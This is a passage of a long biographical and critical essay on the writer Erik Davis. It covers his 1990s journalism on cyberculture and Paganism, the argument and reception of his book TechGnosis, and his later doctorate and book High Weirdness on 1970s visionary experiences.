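# Erik Davis: his career from 1990s technology journalism to Burning Shore

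## Reporting on cyberculture, religion and music in the 1990s

Erik Davis (born 1967) is an American writer on technology, religion, music and drugs. He earned a degree in English at Yale in 1988 and, according to the *Bio* on his website, spent six years as a freelance journalist in New York before moving to San Francisco, where he still lives. His first and best-known book, *TechGnosis*, came out in 1998. He later wrote books on Led Zeppelin (2005) and California's spiritual landscape (2006), completed a doctorate in religious studies at Rice University (2015), and published *High Weirdness* (2019) and *Blotter* (2024), a history of LSD blotter art. He hosted the podcast Expanding Mind for about a decade, until 2019, and now writes the newsletter Burning Shore.

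### Yale and the Village Voice

Davis learned to write at Yale, both in class and at a student paper called Nadine, where he reviewed rock records. In class he took to French literary theory and close reading, the line-by-line discussion of a single text. At Nadine, he said in an interview for *Pop Apocalypse* (2024), a podcast from the Center for the Study of World Religions at Harvard Divinity School, his "over-the-top druggie voice had a home".

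Davis wrote his senior thesis on Philip K. Dick, the Californian science fiction writer whose characters often discover that their world is fake. According to *Erik Davis*, a profile on Erowid, a website about psychoactive drugs, the thesis was about Dick and postmodern gnosticism. Gnosticism is the modern name for a group of ancient religious movements that believed the material world was a flawed creation, in many versions made by a lesser god called the demiurge. They taught that secret knowledge, or gnosis, frees the soul from the material world. The critic Harold Bloom often spoke about Gnosticism at Yale, and Davis began to read the ancient texts alongside Dick and Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist of simulation.

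After graduating, he sold the Village Voice a review of Celtic Frost, a Swiss heavy metal band, and the Voice became his main outlet. It was an alternative weekly, a type of city newspaper that focused on the arts, local politics and opinionated personal writing and left most daily news to others. Freelance critics could still live on such work in New York. Davis wrote in *Techgnostic Times* (2023) that even his odder subjects needed "a hook into the Now", and that each issue spent only a week on the newsstands. In his *Techgnosis Afterword* (2015), he credits a few "highly tolerant" editors with letting him cover everything from cosmic heavy metal to posthumanist philosophy and *The X-Files*.

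Davis often used an article's hook as a pretext. In *Technomancer* (1989), an essay for the paper's literary supplement, the hook was a trickle of posthumous books by Dick, many of whose novels were then hard to find in the United States. Davis argued that the animism early humans had projected onto nature returned in Dick's fiction as a property of machines and media. He connected this with the demiurge. In *Time Out of Joint* (1959), a man in a 1950s suburb makes his living by winning a newspaper puzzle contest, until he finds out that the year is 1996 and that the military built the town around him because his answers predict where enemy bombs will land. Davis called most of Dick's work "clunky, uneven, and occasionally awful". *Erik Davis on PKD* (2008), a post on the blog Total Dickhead, traces the stock blurb on Vintage's Dick paperbacks to the essay. The post quotes the blurb as calling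 Dick "a rich prophet of the changing counterculture". The text on Davis's website has "product" instead of "prophet", and its list continues with one more item, "a lunatic", which Vintage left out.

Writing about music gave Davis practice in observing an audience. *Terminal Dreams* (1989), on the Canadian metal band Voivod, begins behind the till of a record shop in Harvard Square, where he had spent a summer watching the sullen boys who came in from the suburbs to buy thrash. He seldom wrote about hip-hop but learned a good deal from it. He told the Center for the Study of World Religions that a sample in a Public Enemy track works as sound for everybody and as a joke for those who recognise the source. His own paragraphs work similarly, and can be hard to follow for readers who miss the references.

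Davis also reviewed television. On 18 May 1993 the Voice ran his review of the six-hour miniseries *Wild Palms* under the headline "Nothing Is Real". His website lists the review as *David Lynch's Wild Palms* (1993), although Lynch did not make the series. In the series, set in Los Angeles in 2007, a senator controls a therapy cult, a holographic television network and a drug that makes the holograms feel solid. Davis noticed that reality in the story is a construct, as its villain believes, and that the danger comes from powerful people who know this and use it. He also warned that newcomers would be baffled and that the intrigues never cohere.

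Davis's journalism also covered religion. *My Favorite Martians* (February 1993) compares UFO encounters with older meetings between humans and gods. R.U. Sirius, a founder of the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000, recalled in *The god of the information age is a trickster* (1998) that he first noticed Davis through a Voice piece on UFO literature, very likely this one. Sirius called it the first "uncynical yet smart" treatment he had seen since Jung's.

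### The Cyberthon and LambdaMOO

Davis traces his turn towards technology to one trip. In October 1990 he flew to San Francisco for the Cyberthon, a 24-hour exhibition of virtual reality. The record that accompanies Matisse Enzer's *Cyberthon plans* (1990) names the Whole Earth Institute as organiser and the sound stage of Colossal Pictures as the site. (A newspaper profile reproduced in Terence McKenna Archives' *Random Item #21* comes with an introduction that puts the event in 1991. That cannot be right, since *COMPUTE!* (1991) reported in its June issue that it had taken place "last October", and McKenna's *Virtual Reality Interview* (1990), recorded there, carries the date 7 October 1990.)

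At the Cyberthon, Timothy Leary and Terence McKenna, both famous for advocating psychedelic drugs, spoke alongside science fiction writers and engineers. Davis tried on virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier's data-glove equipment and met William Gibson, whose novel *Neuromancer* had made "cyberspace" a common word. He also toured a NASA laboratory with John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead. Davis later called the event his "real initiation" into the mixture of technology and magic that became his subject, although he had already written about spirits in machines in his 1989 essay on Dick. In San Francisco he met people who built the machines and talked about them in the same terms.

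In 1993 he followed Julian Dibbell, a friend and fellow technology writer at the Voice, and opened a dial-up account with Panix, a New York internet provider. The account led him to LambdaMOO, a multi-user dungeon (MUD). A MUD is a shared, text-only world in which players type commands, read descriptions of rooms and objects, and see what other players say and do. Pavel Curtis had started LambdaMOO in 1990 on his workstation at the research centre Xerox PARC, and in his paper *Mudding* he counted well over 3,500 players from more than a dozen countries. Unlike early MUDs, which were combat games, LambdaMOO had no score or goal, and players could add their own rooms and objects.

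Davis spent six weeks of that summer there and neglected his work. He described the experience in *It's a Mud, Mud, Mud, Mud World*, published in the Voice on 22 February 1994. On his first visit he started a lawnmower that another player had programmed, and it cut his character to pieces and sent him to Hell. LambdaMOO appealed to him partly as a journalist, because he was used to writing alone and rarely seeing how readers responded, whereas other players answered at once. The attraction was also physical, which was more surprising. When a network fault filled his screen with random characters and disconnected him, his sense of space shrank to the size of the monitor, and he realised how strongly he had felt that he was in a place.

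This gave him his clearest account of why magic suits computers. A MUD is made of language, so changing the language changes the world. Spells, shape-shifting and telepathy are therefore useful names for what the code lets a player do. The argument holds inside the program, where a database carries out the spell, but it gives no reason to think that words have such power anywhere else.

Davis was less good on the harm players could do to one another. Dibbell's own report on LambdaMOO, *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993), which the Voice had published two months earlier, gives a much better idea of it. It describes how one player used a programmed doll to force sexual acts on other people's characters. Davis knew that players lied, conned and seduced one another, yet he recommended accepting uncertain identity as "a gift from the tricksters of cyberspace", or at least as a condition of taking part.

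### "Technopagans"

Davis also found sources on LambdaMOO, among them a circle of anarchist Pagans. He was already working the material into an essay, which became the seed of his first book, when he introduced some of these people to a much larger readership in July 1995. They appeared in *TechnoPagans*, a feature for Wired, the San Francisco magazine of digital business and culture. Modern Paganism is a loose religious movement that revives the gods, seasonal festivals and magic of pre-Christian Europe. Davis gave estimates of 100,000 to 300,000 American Pagans and wrote that a "startling number" worked with computers. He had little evidence for the second claim. Margot Adler, a radio reporter and witch, had surveyed Pagans in 1985 and found an "amazingly" high share in technical jobs, but Davis gave no percentage. One explanation from her respondents was that the industry hired clever,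 unconventional people.

To Davis, the Renaissance art of memory looked like an early design for a computer interface. Magicians who practised it imagined a building, placed information behind vivid images in its rooms, and retrieved it by walking through the building in their minds. Davis's main example of the connection between magic and computing was Mark Pesce, an MIT dropout and practising witch who had created VRML, the Virtual Reality Modeling Language. VRML describes three-dimensional scenes that visitors can move through, with links attached to the objects in them, much as HTML describes web pages. Pesce and Tony Parisi had also made WorldView, a browser for such scenes, and Netscape and Silicon Graphics were among the companies that endorsed VRML. Pesce told Davis that he had been puzzling over how networked computers could maintain one shared space without a central computer controlling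 it, when he saw in his mind a web whose every part reflected every other part. Someone told him only afterwards about the jewelled net of the god Indra in Buddhist teaching, which has the same structure.

The centrepiece is a ritual called CyberSamhain. Samhain is the Celtic festival behind Halloween, when Pagans believe the border between the living and the dead is thinnest. Pesce wanted to use it to bless WorldView as a passage into the network. A few days before Halloween, most likely in 1994, an audience of multimedia students and business people came to a performance space in San Francisco expecting to learn about the web. Pagan rituals usually open by calling on four "Watchtowers", guardians of the elements who stand at the compass points of a circle. For these, Pesce used four networked PCs, connected to the internet through a fifth. Each screen showed a different view of the same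 virtual altar, which he had placed at 0,0,0, the centre of WorldView's space. He cast the circle in rhyme. Then his mentor, Owen Rowley, led everyone in a dance about death, under a cloth that stood for the Reaper's scythe.

Davis danced too. He introduces himself as "a longtime participant-observer in the Pagan community", using the anthropologists' term for a researcher who joins in the life under study. Holding a stranger's sweaty shoulder, he thought of the futurists who promise that technology will free people from the body and from death, and found their wish unbalanced. The ritual, part of a religion of nature and the body, gave him a reason to distrust some of the enthusiasm that Wired was promoting. Later he interviewed a friend called legba inside another MUD, where he appeared as a grey alien and drank canned peaches through a silver straw.

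Davis told the Center for the Study of World Religions that entering a temple is like taking a drug, in that you go along with it and ask the next morning what happened. In Linda Castellani's *Erik Davis* (2000), a public discussion on the early online community the WELL, he called himself more of an observer who falls briefly into "an obsessive rapture" and comes back to report. He added that he cared more about how belief systems work than about whether they are true.

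This got him candid interviews and scenes that a hostile reporter would have missed, and it kept him from sneering. It also left gaps, since no independent engineer assesses Pesce's account of his protocol and the only sceptics about enchanted computers are unnamed "industry observers". Davis instead conveys doubt through his own tone, writing of "loopy talk" and New Age kitsch, and at the end he admits that he has seen no visions on his PowerBook.

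### Two forecasts from 1995

Davis thought that VRML and WorldView "may well end up catalyzing" a true cyberspace of the kind Gibson had imagined, but they did not. VRML became an international standard in 1997, but users generally needed a plug-in to view it, scenes loaded slowly over a modem, and the web remained a collection of flat pages. A successor format, X3D, survives in specialist uses. In the 1999 profile that the Terence McKenna Archives reproduce, Davis said the Cyberthon's hopes had not produced "some great alternative culture", and he had grown critical of people who use mystical language to hype technology. By 2015 he had also stopped thinking of the digital world as a separate place on the far side of the screen, an idea that made less and less sense as phones, sensors and chips spread through ordinary objects. His friend legba had already called the separation between cyberspace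 and the body a "false dichotomy" in the Wired article.

In his other forecast, Davis expected people to treat machines as alive without waiting for one to pass the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Davis wrote that users already regarded their desktops as "pesky, if powerful, sprites", and that as software agents and smart gadgets multiplied, such habits would "leave the Turing test in the dust". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early statements about the internet's future, lists the passage as a prediction, though it has no deadline and nothing to measure.

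Now that chatbots are in mass use, Davis looks right about the habit. People thank chatbots, confide in them and quarrel with them, though many of these people would deny that anybody is there. Davis had met this half-belief among the Pagans, some of whom thought their gods were no more or less real than Captain Kirk. But he expected the effect to come from a whole environment of devices too complicated for even experts to grasp. Fluent typed conversation contributed most. Turing's test of that ability is still relevant, and current chatbots can pass for human in short exchanges.

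He also dismissed too quickly the objection that all this mystifies "essentially dumb machines", replying only that it was too late. A reporter can describe what belief in Pagan gods does for people without settling whether the gods exist. The question of what a chatbot really is is harder to set aside, since someone who takes its advice needs to know what it understands and where it fails. Davis came closer to the present in his 1994 piece on MUDs, which briefly described "bots", programmed characters that greeted players and asked them questions. Newcomers easily mistook them for people, and some players added to the confusion by pretending to be bots.

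## TechGnosis: the argument, the making and the reception

### From essay to book

*TechGnosis* began as a 1993 essay, "TechGnosis: Magic, Memory, and the Angels of Information". The cultural critic Mark Dery published it in an issue of the *South Atlantic Quarterly* that he edited, and reprinted it a year later in his anthology *Flame Wars*. Davis's website hosts the essay as *Techgnosis* (1994).

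Davis wrote that computers were installing a new dimension, "the space of information", which people would need imagination as well as analysis to navigate. He looked for precedents in Hermeticism, a tradition of magic and philosophy based on late-antique texts that Renaissance scholars thought were as old as Moses. Its magicians collected enormous numbers of names, signs and astrological correspondences, and needed ways to organise them. Davis discussed memory palaces, which he later described for Wired, and the wheels of Ramon Lull, a medieval philosopher from Majorca. Lull wrote letters standing for the qualities of God around the rims of nested wheels, then turned the wheels to produce new combinations of ideas. Centuries later, the German philosopher Werner Künzel translated the system into the programming language COBOL.

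Davis said that he wanted to invoke "a network of resonances" and not to trace lines of influence. He was good at finding resonances. For example, he compared the opening of *Adventure*, a 1970s text game in which the player stands at the end of a road in a forest, with the opening of Dante's *Inferno*. The comparison works even if the programmers never read Dante, because in both works a traveller moves through places that have a second meaning and has to decode them to get any further. Davis was less convincing when he did claim influence. He wrote that Lull's art influenced Leibniz's development of calculus, but Leibniz took from Lull the idea of combining concepts by rule, which belongs to the history of logic rather than calculus.

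Over the next few years Davis turned this essay and a number of his articles into a book. In Castellani's discussion on the WELL he said that reusing old work was "not half as efficient as it sounds". He had written each piece for its own occasion, and some passages "crankily refused" to fit the new structure. Pieces on Mormon genealogical computing and on pagan Star Trek fans did not fit at all. The chapter on cyberspace, which had the most recycled material, took by far the longest. "The Alchemical Fire", a chapter on electricity, had the least, and he wrote it faster than anything except the conclusion. It remained perhaps his favourite. Harmony Books published the book in October 1998.

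### The argument

Davis disliked having to state a thesis, but he offered one on the WELL: technology has not "squelched" the kinds of thought people associate with myth, magic and religion. Humans have lived with tools for far longer than with rationalism, so a society full of machines need not be rational.

The rest of the argument concerns communication technologies. Davis writes in the book that whenever people invent an important new device for communicating, they "partially reconstruct the self and its world" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Erik Davis'*). A voice leaves the body that made it, or a reply comes at once from someone a thousand miles away, and nobody has habits for dealing with this yet. Davis thinks of the result as a new space. Because people have no experience of it, they fill it with their existing hopes and fears, many of them religious. These hopes and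 fears then affect what people think the technology is and what they expect from it.

Davis had defended part of this argument while he was still working on the book. Richard Barbrook, a British media theorist, had dismissed the mysticism of cyberculture as a relic of an earlier stage of civilisation, and Dery had argued that such dreams drew energy away from political work. Davis replied in a talk, published as *Technoculture and the Religious Imagination* (1997). He borrowed from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that modern thought separates nature from culture while modern science and industry keep producing mixtures of the two. Davis gave the example of a traditional Inuit hunter, who draws no line between the polar bear as useful meat and the polar bear as a figure in a sacred order. He thought that computer networks were producing new mixtures of this kind, and that the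 mysticism around them was a symptom of this change rather than a relic. The idea is attractive but so general that it is hard to say what would count against it, and it is more convincing when Davis applies it to a particular machine.

### The celestial telegraph

His best example is the electric telegraph, which he also described in *Electricity, Magnets, and Vibes* (1999), an essay for the British music magazine The Wire. Electricity had a mystical reputation before the telegraph. Early writers had borrowed the language of alchemy and called it the "ethereal fire", and in the eighteenth century Franz Anton Mesmer had treated patients with a supposed force he called animal magnetism.

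In 1844 Samuel Morse, a failed painter with $30,000 from Congress, sent the first official message by wire between Washington and Baltimore, "What hath God wrought". A switch broke an electric current into pulses, and a code turned the pulses into letters. A message could now arrive almost instantly as a series of taps, without a messenger. People expected a great deal of the telegraph. In *The ghosts in our machines* (1998), his Salon review of *TechGnosis*, Andrew Brown picked out an 1846 prediction that it would bring everyone on earth into "one intellectual neighborhood".

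In 1848 the Fox sisters of Hydesville, New York, reported that they were exchanging knocks with a dead pedlar. Spiritualism, the religious movement that followed, taught that the dead survive and can talk to the living through mediums. Its followers called it a "celestial telegraph", and their most popular newspaper in the 1850s was The Spiritual Telegraph. The comparison made it seem less absurd that something like the invisible current that carried the words of a friend in another city might also carry the words of the dead, and it let Spiritualists present séances as experiments.

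Spiritualism also influenced people who built the machines. Thomas Watson, who made most of Alexander Graham Bell's early telephones, regarded it as a science. He reasoned that a medium turned some kind of radiation into knocks, just as a telegraph instrument turned pulses of electricity into taps, and he believed that spirits were helping the telephone along. Late at night he listened to the snaps and chirps on a telephone circuit and wondered whether they came from explosions on the sun or from another planet. His case shows that a capable engineer could understand his own invention in Spiritualist terms, but Davis does not show that this made any difference to how the telephone worked.

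Other historians support the general point. Richard J. Noakes, who has studied a Victorian engineer involved in both the Atlantic cable and Spiritualism, writes that many people at the time had trouble telling the two apart. But Davis goes too far when he calls the Fox sisters' knocks "spectral echoes" of Morse's dots and dashes. Knocking ghosts are older than the telegraph. In 1762 crowds went to a house in Cock Lane, London, to hear one that answered questions with one knock for yes and two for no. The telegraph gave people a new explanation for such knocks and a reason to take them seriously, which is enough for Davis's argument.

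### The Omega Point, the Extropians and "The Spiritual Cyborg"

Much of the book deals with the twentieth century. One of the book's central figures is Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist whose superiors forbade him to publish his speculative writings. Teilhard believed that as evolution makes matter more complex, it also makes it more conscious. He thought human minds, joined by language and later by radio, television and what he called "those astounding electronic computers", were forming a layer of thought around the planet, which he named the noosphere. He expected it to grow denser until it converged on the Omega Point, where Christ would return and matter would pass into spirit.

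Internet enthusiasts adopted Teilhard, who died in 1955. Davis reworked his pages on Teilhard for a French art magazine. The piece, titled *The Omega Network* (2008) on his website, compares the Omega Point with the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. Davis granted that there were "compelling technological and even scientific reasons" to expect something of the sort, but he thought it closely resembled older religious accounts of the end of history. He had less faith than Teilhard in the merging of minds, which he wrote might feel more like "an identity crisis" to someone losing their privacy.

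The Extropians, a Californian movement of the 1990s, hoped to overcome human limits with smart drugs and artificial body parts, and eventually to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Davis noticed that, although they were materialists, they had arrived at something like the Gnostic story, in which the body is a trap and knowledge is the way out. He wrote that even a strict materialist who thinks of the mind as information can dream of "slipping the incorporeal spark of the self through the jaws of death".

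The likeness between Gnosticism and mind uploading helps explain why uploading appeals to people, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can copy a mind. An Extropian could accept everything Davis says about Gnosticism and still treat uploading as an engineering problem. Similarly, a forecast of the Singularity can resemble the Book of Revelation, but the resemblance doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

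In his 2015 afterword Davis called "The Spiritual Cyborg" the most important chapter in the book. It describes people who accept the bleakest scientific picture of a human being, as a kind of robot controlled by genes and habits, and make a spiritual practice out of it. One example is G.I. Gurdjieff, a spiritual teacher of the early twentieth century who told his pupils that they were machines. He had them observe their automatic reactions, since noticing a reaction gives a person a chance to change it. Another example is Scientology, which also monitors people's mental states in order to alter them. In Davis's phrase, "skepticism becomes a tool of spirit". In this chapter the scientific picture itself gives people a new form of religion. This matters because it answers a simpler version of Davis's thesis, in which religion merely survives in the gaps that science has left.

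In *Techgnostic Times* Davis admits that *TechGnosis* "did not dwell much on artificial intelligence per se". He did discuss it in his 1998 interview with Sirius, where he predicted that machine consciousness would provoke "all sorts of fears, fantasies and polytheistic projections" as people became more inclined to treat machines as human. He then said that "the real questions" would come from biotechnology and genetic engineering. The first prediction was good, but he was wrong to rank biotechnology and genetic engineering above artificial intelligence, at least for the following quarter century.

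### Reviews and objections

American reviewers largely ignored the book, and Davis did not get the notice he had hoped for in publications such as the New York Times and the New Yorker. The trade press was divided. Publishers Weekly's friendly notice, *Techgnosis* (1998), promised "an exhilarating ride" but found Davis's position "sometimes opaque". Kirkus Reviews' *TECHGNOSIS* called the book a "challenging mishmash", said that it spent too long on cults and too little on technology, and suggested that Davis should have expanded any one chapter into a book. British critics were warmer, and Davis felt that they "got it".

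One of them, the music critic Simon Reynolds, also raised the most serious objection. In his Guardian review, which he reposted as *techgnosis* (2017), he wrote that the book "succeeds brilliantly" in showing how science and spirituality depend on each other. But he disliked the role Davis had chosen for himself, "a sacred ironist or a visionary skeptic". Reynolds pointed out that scientists and mystics both claim to know how reality works. A writer who treats every such claim as provisional gives up the one thing they have in common, so he does not hold a middle position between them.

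On the WELL, Davis told a reader with a similar complaint that arguments about belief are a waste of time. He compared them to party politics, where the only question is whose side you are on. He preferred to ask how a belief organises perception and what kinds of story it encourages. He had also challenged himself to please both atheist critics and thoughtful New Age readers, and was delighted that the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling and the human-potential teacher Jean Houston loved the book.

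This works well for the telegraph, since a reader can follow the episode without deciding whether the pedlar's ghost was real. But Davis did not always stay neutral. Later in the same discussion, talking about people's fears of mobile phones and power lines, he said he provisionally accepted the existence of an "energy body" that permeates the flesh, and that the fears might arise because these bodies were "suffering mightily". This is a factual claim with no good evidence for it. Setting aside the question of truth also let Davis avoid examining some of his own beliefs.

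*The Archetypes in the Machine*, a review in the American religious journal First Things, called the book a "fascinating survey" and accepted most of its description of online religion, but also passed the judgement that Davis had withheld. The reviewer argued that Gnostics want freedom from constraint, but any self-regulating system soon develops unexpected properties, so people who flee the constraints of matter into computer networks will only find other constraints there. He thought Davis meant this when he wrote at the end of the book that "Hermes has snuck into Mission Control". He was probably right, since Hermes is the Greek god of messages and also a trickster, and Davis told Sirius that technology resembles a trickster because it "constantly hoodwinks us with unintended consequences".

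Another objection came from *Haunted Media* (2000), a book on the same subject by the media historian Jeffrey Sconce. Sconce argued that historians must do more than observe that mystical fantasies return with each new medium; they must also show how the fantasies change and what changed them in each period. Davis was reading the book during the WELL discussion and was annoyed that it did not cite his. He conceded that Sconce was "right here", but said that he believed more than Sconce did in a deep structure beneath the changes and that the "relentless historicizing" of academic cultural studies bored him. He then gave an example that supported Sconce's argument. The Spiritualists had welcomed invisible forces as a way to reach the dead, while their successors a century and a half later feared that invisible forces would penetrate their bodies and give them cancer.

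Davis's argument can explain why people have fantasies about new media, but not why hope prevails in one decade and dread in another. Explaining that requires knowing who owned the equipment, what it cost and how often it failed. More recent work on Spiritualism has examined such practical conditions. Geoghegan, another media historian, argues that the uncanny experiences people usually attribute to the telegraph's power to connect distant places had more to do with its gaps and delays. On this account, Spiritualists were responding to a network that did not yet work as its promoters had promised.

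Reviewers also criticized the prose. Brown, who admired the book and wished he had written it, also wished that someone had "aggressively edited" it. He wrote that most books that need editing are too long and say too little, but this one "is too short and says too much", and that without taking notes he could barely remember what he had read. The harshest review appeared in Newsday, a Long Island newspaper. Davis recalled on the WELL in 2000 that its author had complained about the "smell of the bong" wafting through the writing. By 2023 he remembered the phrase as "the stink of the bong". Davis was quoting from memory both times, so the exact words are uncertain.

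Davis defended the style as part of the argument. He wanted readers to feel what new technology does to people before they can put it into words, and he deliberately avoided the explanations of how things work that fill most popular technology books. "I stayed on the level of surfaces and stories," he said, "because that's where the images breed." This answers the charge of carelessness, but his discussion of the telegraph counts against avoiding such explanations as a general policy. Readers understand why spirits should knock in code because Davis explains Morse's switch.

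### Later readers and later editions

The book had a modest start, but Davis says it slowly spread among artists, musicians, programmers and scholars on the fringes of their fields. His CV lists translations into five languages. The first Spanish translation came out in Argentina in 2023.

That August the Irish novelist Rob Doyle published a long essay on the book in the online magazine UnHerd. Doyle (2023) thought the book had lasted partly because Davis was "never fully taken in" by the utopian hopes of the 1990s. He was especially struck by Davis's quotation from the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who warned in 1962 that electronic media would create a small world of "panic terrors". Doyle could not think of a better description of online mobs. Davis was pleased, and said of the period's utopianism that he had "sipped the Kool-Aid, but did not quaff". That seems fair, though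 he had been quite enthusiastic about VRML.

Doyle's complaints were similar to those made in 1998. He wished Davis would spend longer developing the ideas he "races over". He also found Davis "a touch self-important" for repeatedly assessing the book's relevance in "a series of overlong afterwords".

Davis has written two afterwords to TechGnosis, the first for a 2004 reissue by the London publisher Serpent's Tail and the second for the 2015 North Atlantic Books edition, which also has a foreword by the philosopher Eugene Thacker. For the 2015 edition he also revised the main text. He cut slang and references to forgotten pop culture, and he changed the book's sense of time because he had written it in what he called "the shadow of millennium", which had since passed. He did not try to add smartphones or social media. Davis has called this "kind of a weird choice". The revisions make the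 book easier to read now but less reliable as a record of the 1990s, so the first edition is the better source for what he thought in 1998.

In the 2015 afterword, Davis gave a darker version of his 1995 forecast that people would treat machines as alive. As everyday objects went online, he expected animism to return in an "anxious" form. He compared it to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. People would suspect a device of having a mind of its own or of working for someone unseen, such as a criminal or a government, and would often be unable to find out whether a human was in control. He thought paranoia accompanied this animism and was "arguably rational" in a world of real surveillance.

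With household devices, the suspicion that people are hidden behind them has proved more accurate than the suspicion that the devices have plans of their own. Few owners of a smart speaker or doorbell camera believe the latter, but they do worry about who else is listening. That worry has a factual basis, since these products send recordings to the companies that make them.

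## Teaching, the Rice doctorate and High Weirdness

### Books and courses after TechGnosis

Davis published three books on narrower subjects between *TechGnosis* and his doctorate. In *Led Zeppelin IV* (2005), part of a series of pocket-sized books about single albums, he takes seriously the occult interests of the band's guitarist Jimmy Page, who bought the English magician Aleister Crowley's Scottish house. For *The Visionary State* (2006), he toured California's religious buildings and landscapes with the photographer Michael Rauner. *Nomad Codes* (2010) collects essays from the 1990s and 2000s on subjects as varied as the dub producer Lee Perry, Burmese spirit mediums, UFO research and the Burning Man festival. In *Review of High Weirdness*, Sawyers (2021) described the collection as a glossary of "contemporary occulture", meaning popular culture that carries occult ideas.

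One of its essays, "Calling Cthulhu", concerns the horror writer H.P. Lovecraft, a materialist who invented a set of monstrous alien gods and a forbidden book about them, the *Necronomicon*. After his death, occultists began to perform rituals to these gods, and several people published a *Necronomicon* of their own. Davis thought Lovecraft's technique had encouraged them. Lovecraft's narrators are often sceptical scholars, and he lists his invented book beside real ones, so readers get used to half-believing. Many of the magicians knew the gods were fictional and reported powerful experiences anyway. Davis's doctorate is about much the same problem.

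He also taught the subject, including a November 2009 online course on Lovecraft's "magickal realism" for the Maybe Logic Academy, an internet school built around the writer Robert Anton Wilson. The CV on Davis's website lists many such short engagements and no permanent post. Universities hired him for single courses, such as "The Spiritual and Visionary in Modern Art" at Berkeley's art department in autumn 2006. He led seminars at Esalen, the retreat centre on the Big Sur coast, including two in 2001 and 2002 with the media critic Douglas Rushkoff and Mark Pesce, whose CyberSamhain ritual he had joined in the 1990s. He later co-founded the Berkeley Alembic, a centre for meditation and related practices, and was still publicising its programme in *Alembic Offerings* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. In 2024 he discussed his career and the academic study of the weird with the Center for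 the Study of World Religions at Harvard Divinity School.

### The doctorate at Rice

In 2010, aged about 43, Davis entered the religion department at Rice University in Houston. In a 2015 interview with the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, quoted on the blog The Teeming Brain, he said he had wanted a PhD for years. It would give him a rest from California and the difficulties of freelance work, and strengthen the scholarly side of his writing. The deciding factor was an invitation from Jeffrey Kripal, then the department's chair, who studies mysticism and the paranormal.

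Kripal had helped create Rice's GEM programme, a doctoral concentration in Gnosticism, esotericism and mysticism. Scholars use "esotericism" to mean Western traditions of hidden or rejected knowledge, such as alchemy, magic and Hermetic philosophy. Few universities teach these subjects at doctoral level, and Frontiers of Knowledge's *Jeffrey J. Kripal* calls the programme the largest of its kind in the world. Davis expected, correctly, that nobody there would force him through "a grad-school cookie cutter". Kripal also sat on Davis's thesis committee, so at least one examiner already believed these subjects deserved sympathetic study.

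Davis first planned to write his dissertation only about Philip K. Dick, the subject of his undergraduate thesis. "At the last moment", he said, he added "a number of other crazy white guys" who had reported contact with alien intelligences in the early 1970s. He defended the dissertation, *High Weirdness: Visionary Experience in the Seventies Counterculture*, in August 2015. His CV dates the degree to 2015, while the dissertation publisher ProQuest lists *High Weirdness* under 2016. Rice has made its copy available online.

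### What a script can and cannot do

Davis started from the work of Ann Taves, a scholar of religion whose *Religious Experience Reconsidered* (2009) questioned whether religious experiences form a natural kind. For example, a man who wakes at night, unable to move, and feels a presence in the room may call it an angel, a demon, an alien or sleep paralysis, depending on what he has heard and read. In Taves's account, the experience becomes religious when he or someone else applies a religious script to it. The script also affects what he notices and remembers, and what he expects the next time. A scholar can study this process without deciding whether the presence was real.

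Davis did not take this approach to the extreme, which would leave nothing to explain except the scripts. Sawyers calls his position "incomplete constructivism." It goes back to the psychologist William James, who held that experience also contains things that no society put there. Psilocybin, for example, acts on the nervous system even of someone who has never read about it.

Davis borrowed another caveat from Bruno Latour, the sociologist whose work he had already used in the 1990s. Latour included objects in his descriptions of how people establish facts, because instruments, documents and microbes affect the result too. He also insisted that people lose control of what they make. Davis applied this to visions, as the literary scholar Devenot (2021) explains in a review for the esotericism journal *Correspondences*. A person may assemble a vision out of old science fiction, and it can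 still take "autonomous flight", surprising and instructing its maker. In his case studies, Davis therefore examines mushrooms, radios, paperbacks and jewellery as closely as he examines people.

### La Chorrera and Sirius

Strange Attractor and the MIT Press published the book version, *High Weirdness: Drugs, Esoterica, and Visionary Experience in the Seventies*, in 2019. Its main subjects are Terence McKenna, Robert Anton Wilson and Dick. All three had their visions between 1971 and 1974, when the hope that the sixties would transform society had collapsed and, in Wilson's words, the survivors "went a bit nuts".

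McKenna and his younger brother Dennis had gone to La Chorrera, a village in the Colombian Amazon, to look for a plant hallucinogen, and found psilocybin mushrooms instead. Davis (2019) describes what followed in an excerpt published by Longreads. One evening in late February 1971, Dennis heard a buzzing in his head. Someone walked past the hut with a transistor radio, and as its sound faded, Dennis made a loud mechanical buzz, then shouted that he did not want to become a giant insect. The brothers built a theory on this. A plucked string makes another string of the same pitch vibrate, and they thought Dennis's voice, tuned to the sound in his head, could turn a mushroom into a holographic version of the philosopher's stone.

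On 4 March they put a mushroom in a circle with drawings from the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination, and hung a butterfly chrysalis nearby. They drank ayahuasca and ate more mushrooms, and Dennis buzzed three times. The mushroom did not change, though both brothers saw it as a tiny planet Earth. According to Grasso's *The Varieties of Psychonautic Experience* (2019), Dennis's trip lasted more than a week and he eventually had to leave the jungle.

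Davis says the brothers drew on science fiction, Carl Jung's writings on alchemy, and Marshall McLuhan's idea that radio turns society into an echo chamber. He adds that radio tuners work by resonance, which helps explain why a passing radio made such an impression on them. Sometimes a source was recognisable in the vision itself. Towards the end of the stay, Terence saw a flying saucer and recognised the three half-spheres underneath it from a famous photograph by George Adamski. Debunkers had identified the saucer in that photograph as part of a Hoover vacuum cleaner.

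Wilson co-wrote *Illuminatus!* (1975), a comic trilogy about conspiracies and secret societies. In the summer of 1973 he was combining LSD with Crowley's rituals, and on 23 July he woke from a dream and wrote down "Sirius is important". He began to find references to the star everywhere, along with the number 23. For more than a year he believed that an intelligence from Sirius was sending him messages. He had already made fun of this way of thinking in *Illuminatus!*, which publicised Discordianism, a joke religion whose Law of Fives holds that everything relates to the number five. One of the religion's founders remarked that the law became more obvious "the harder I look".

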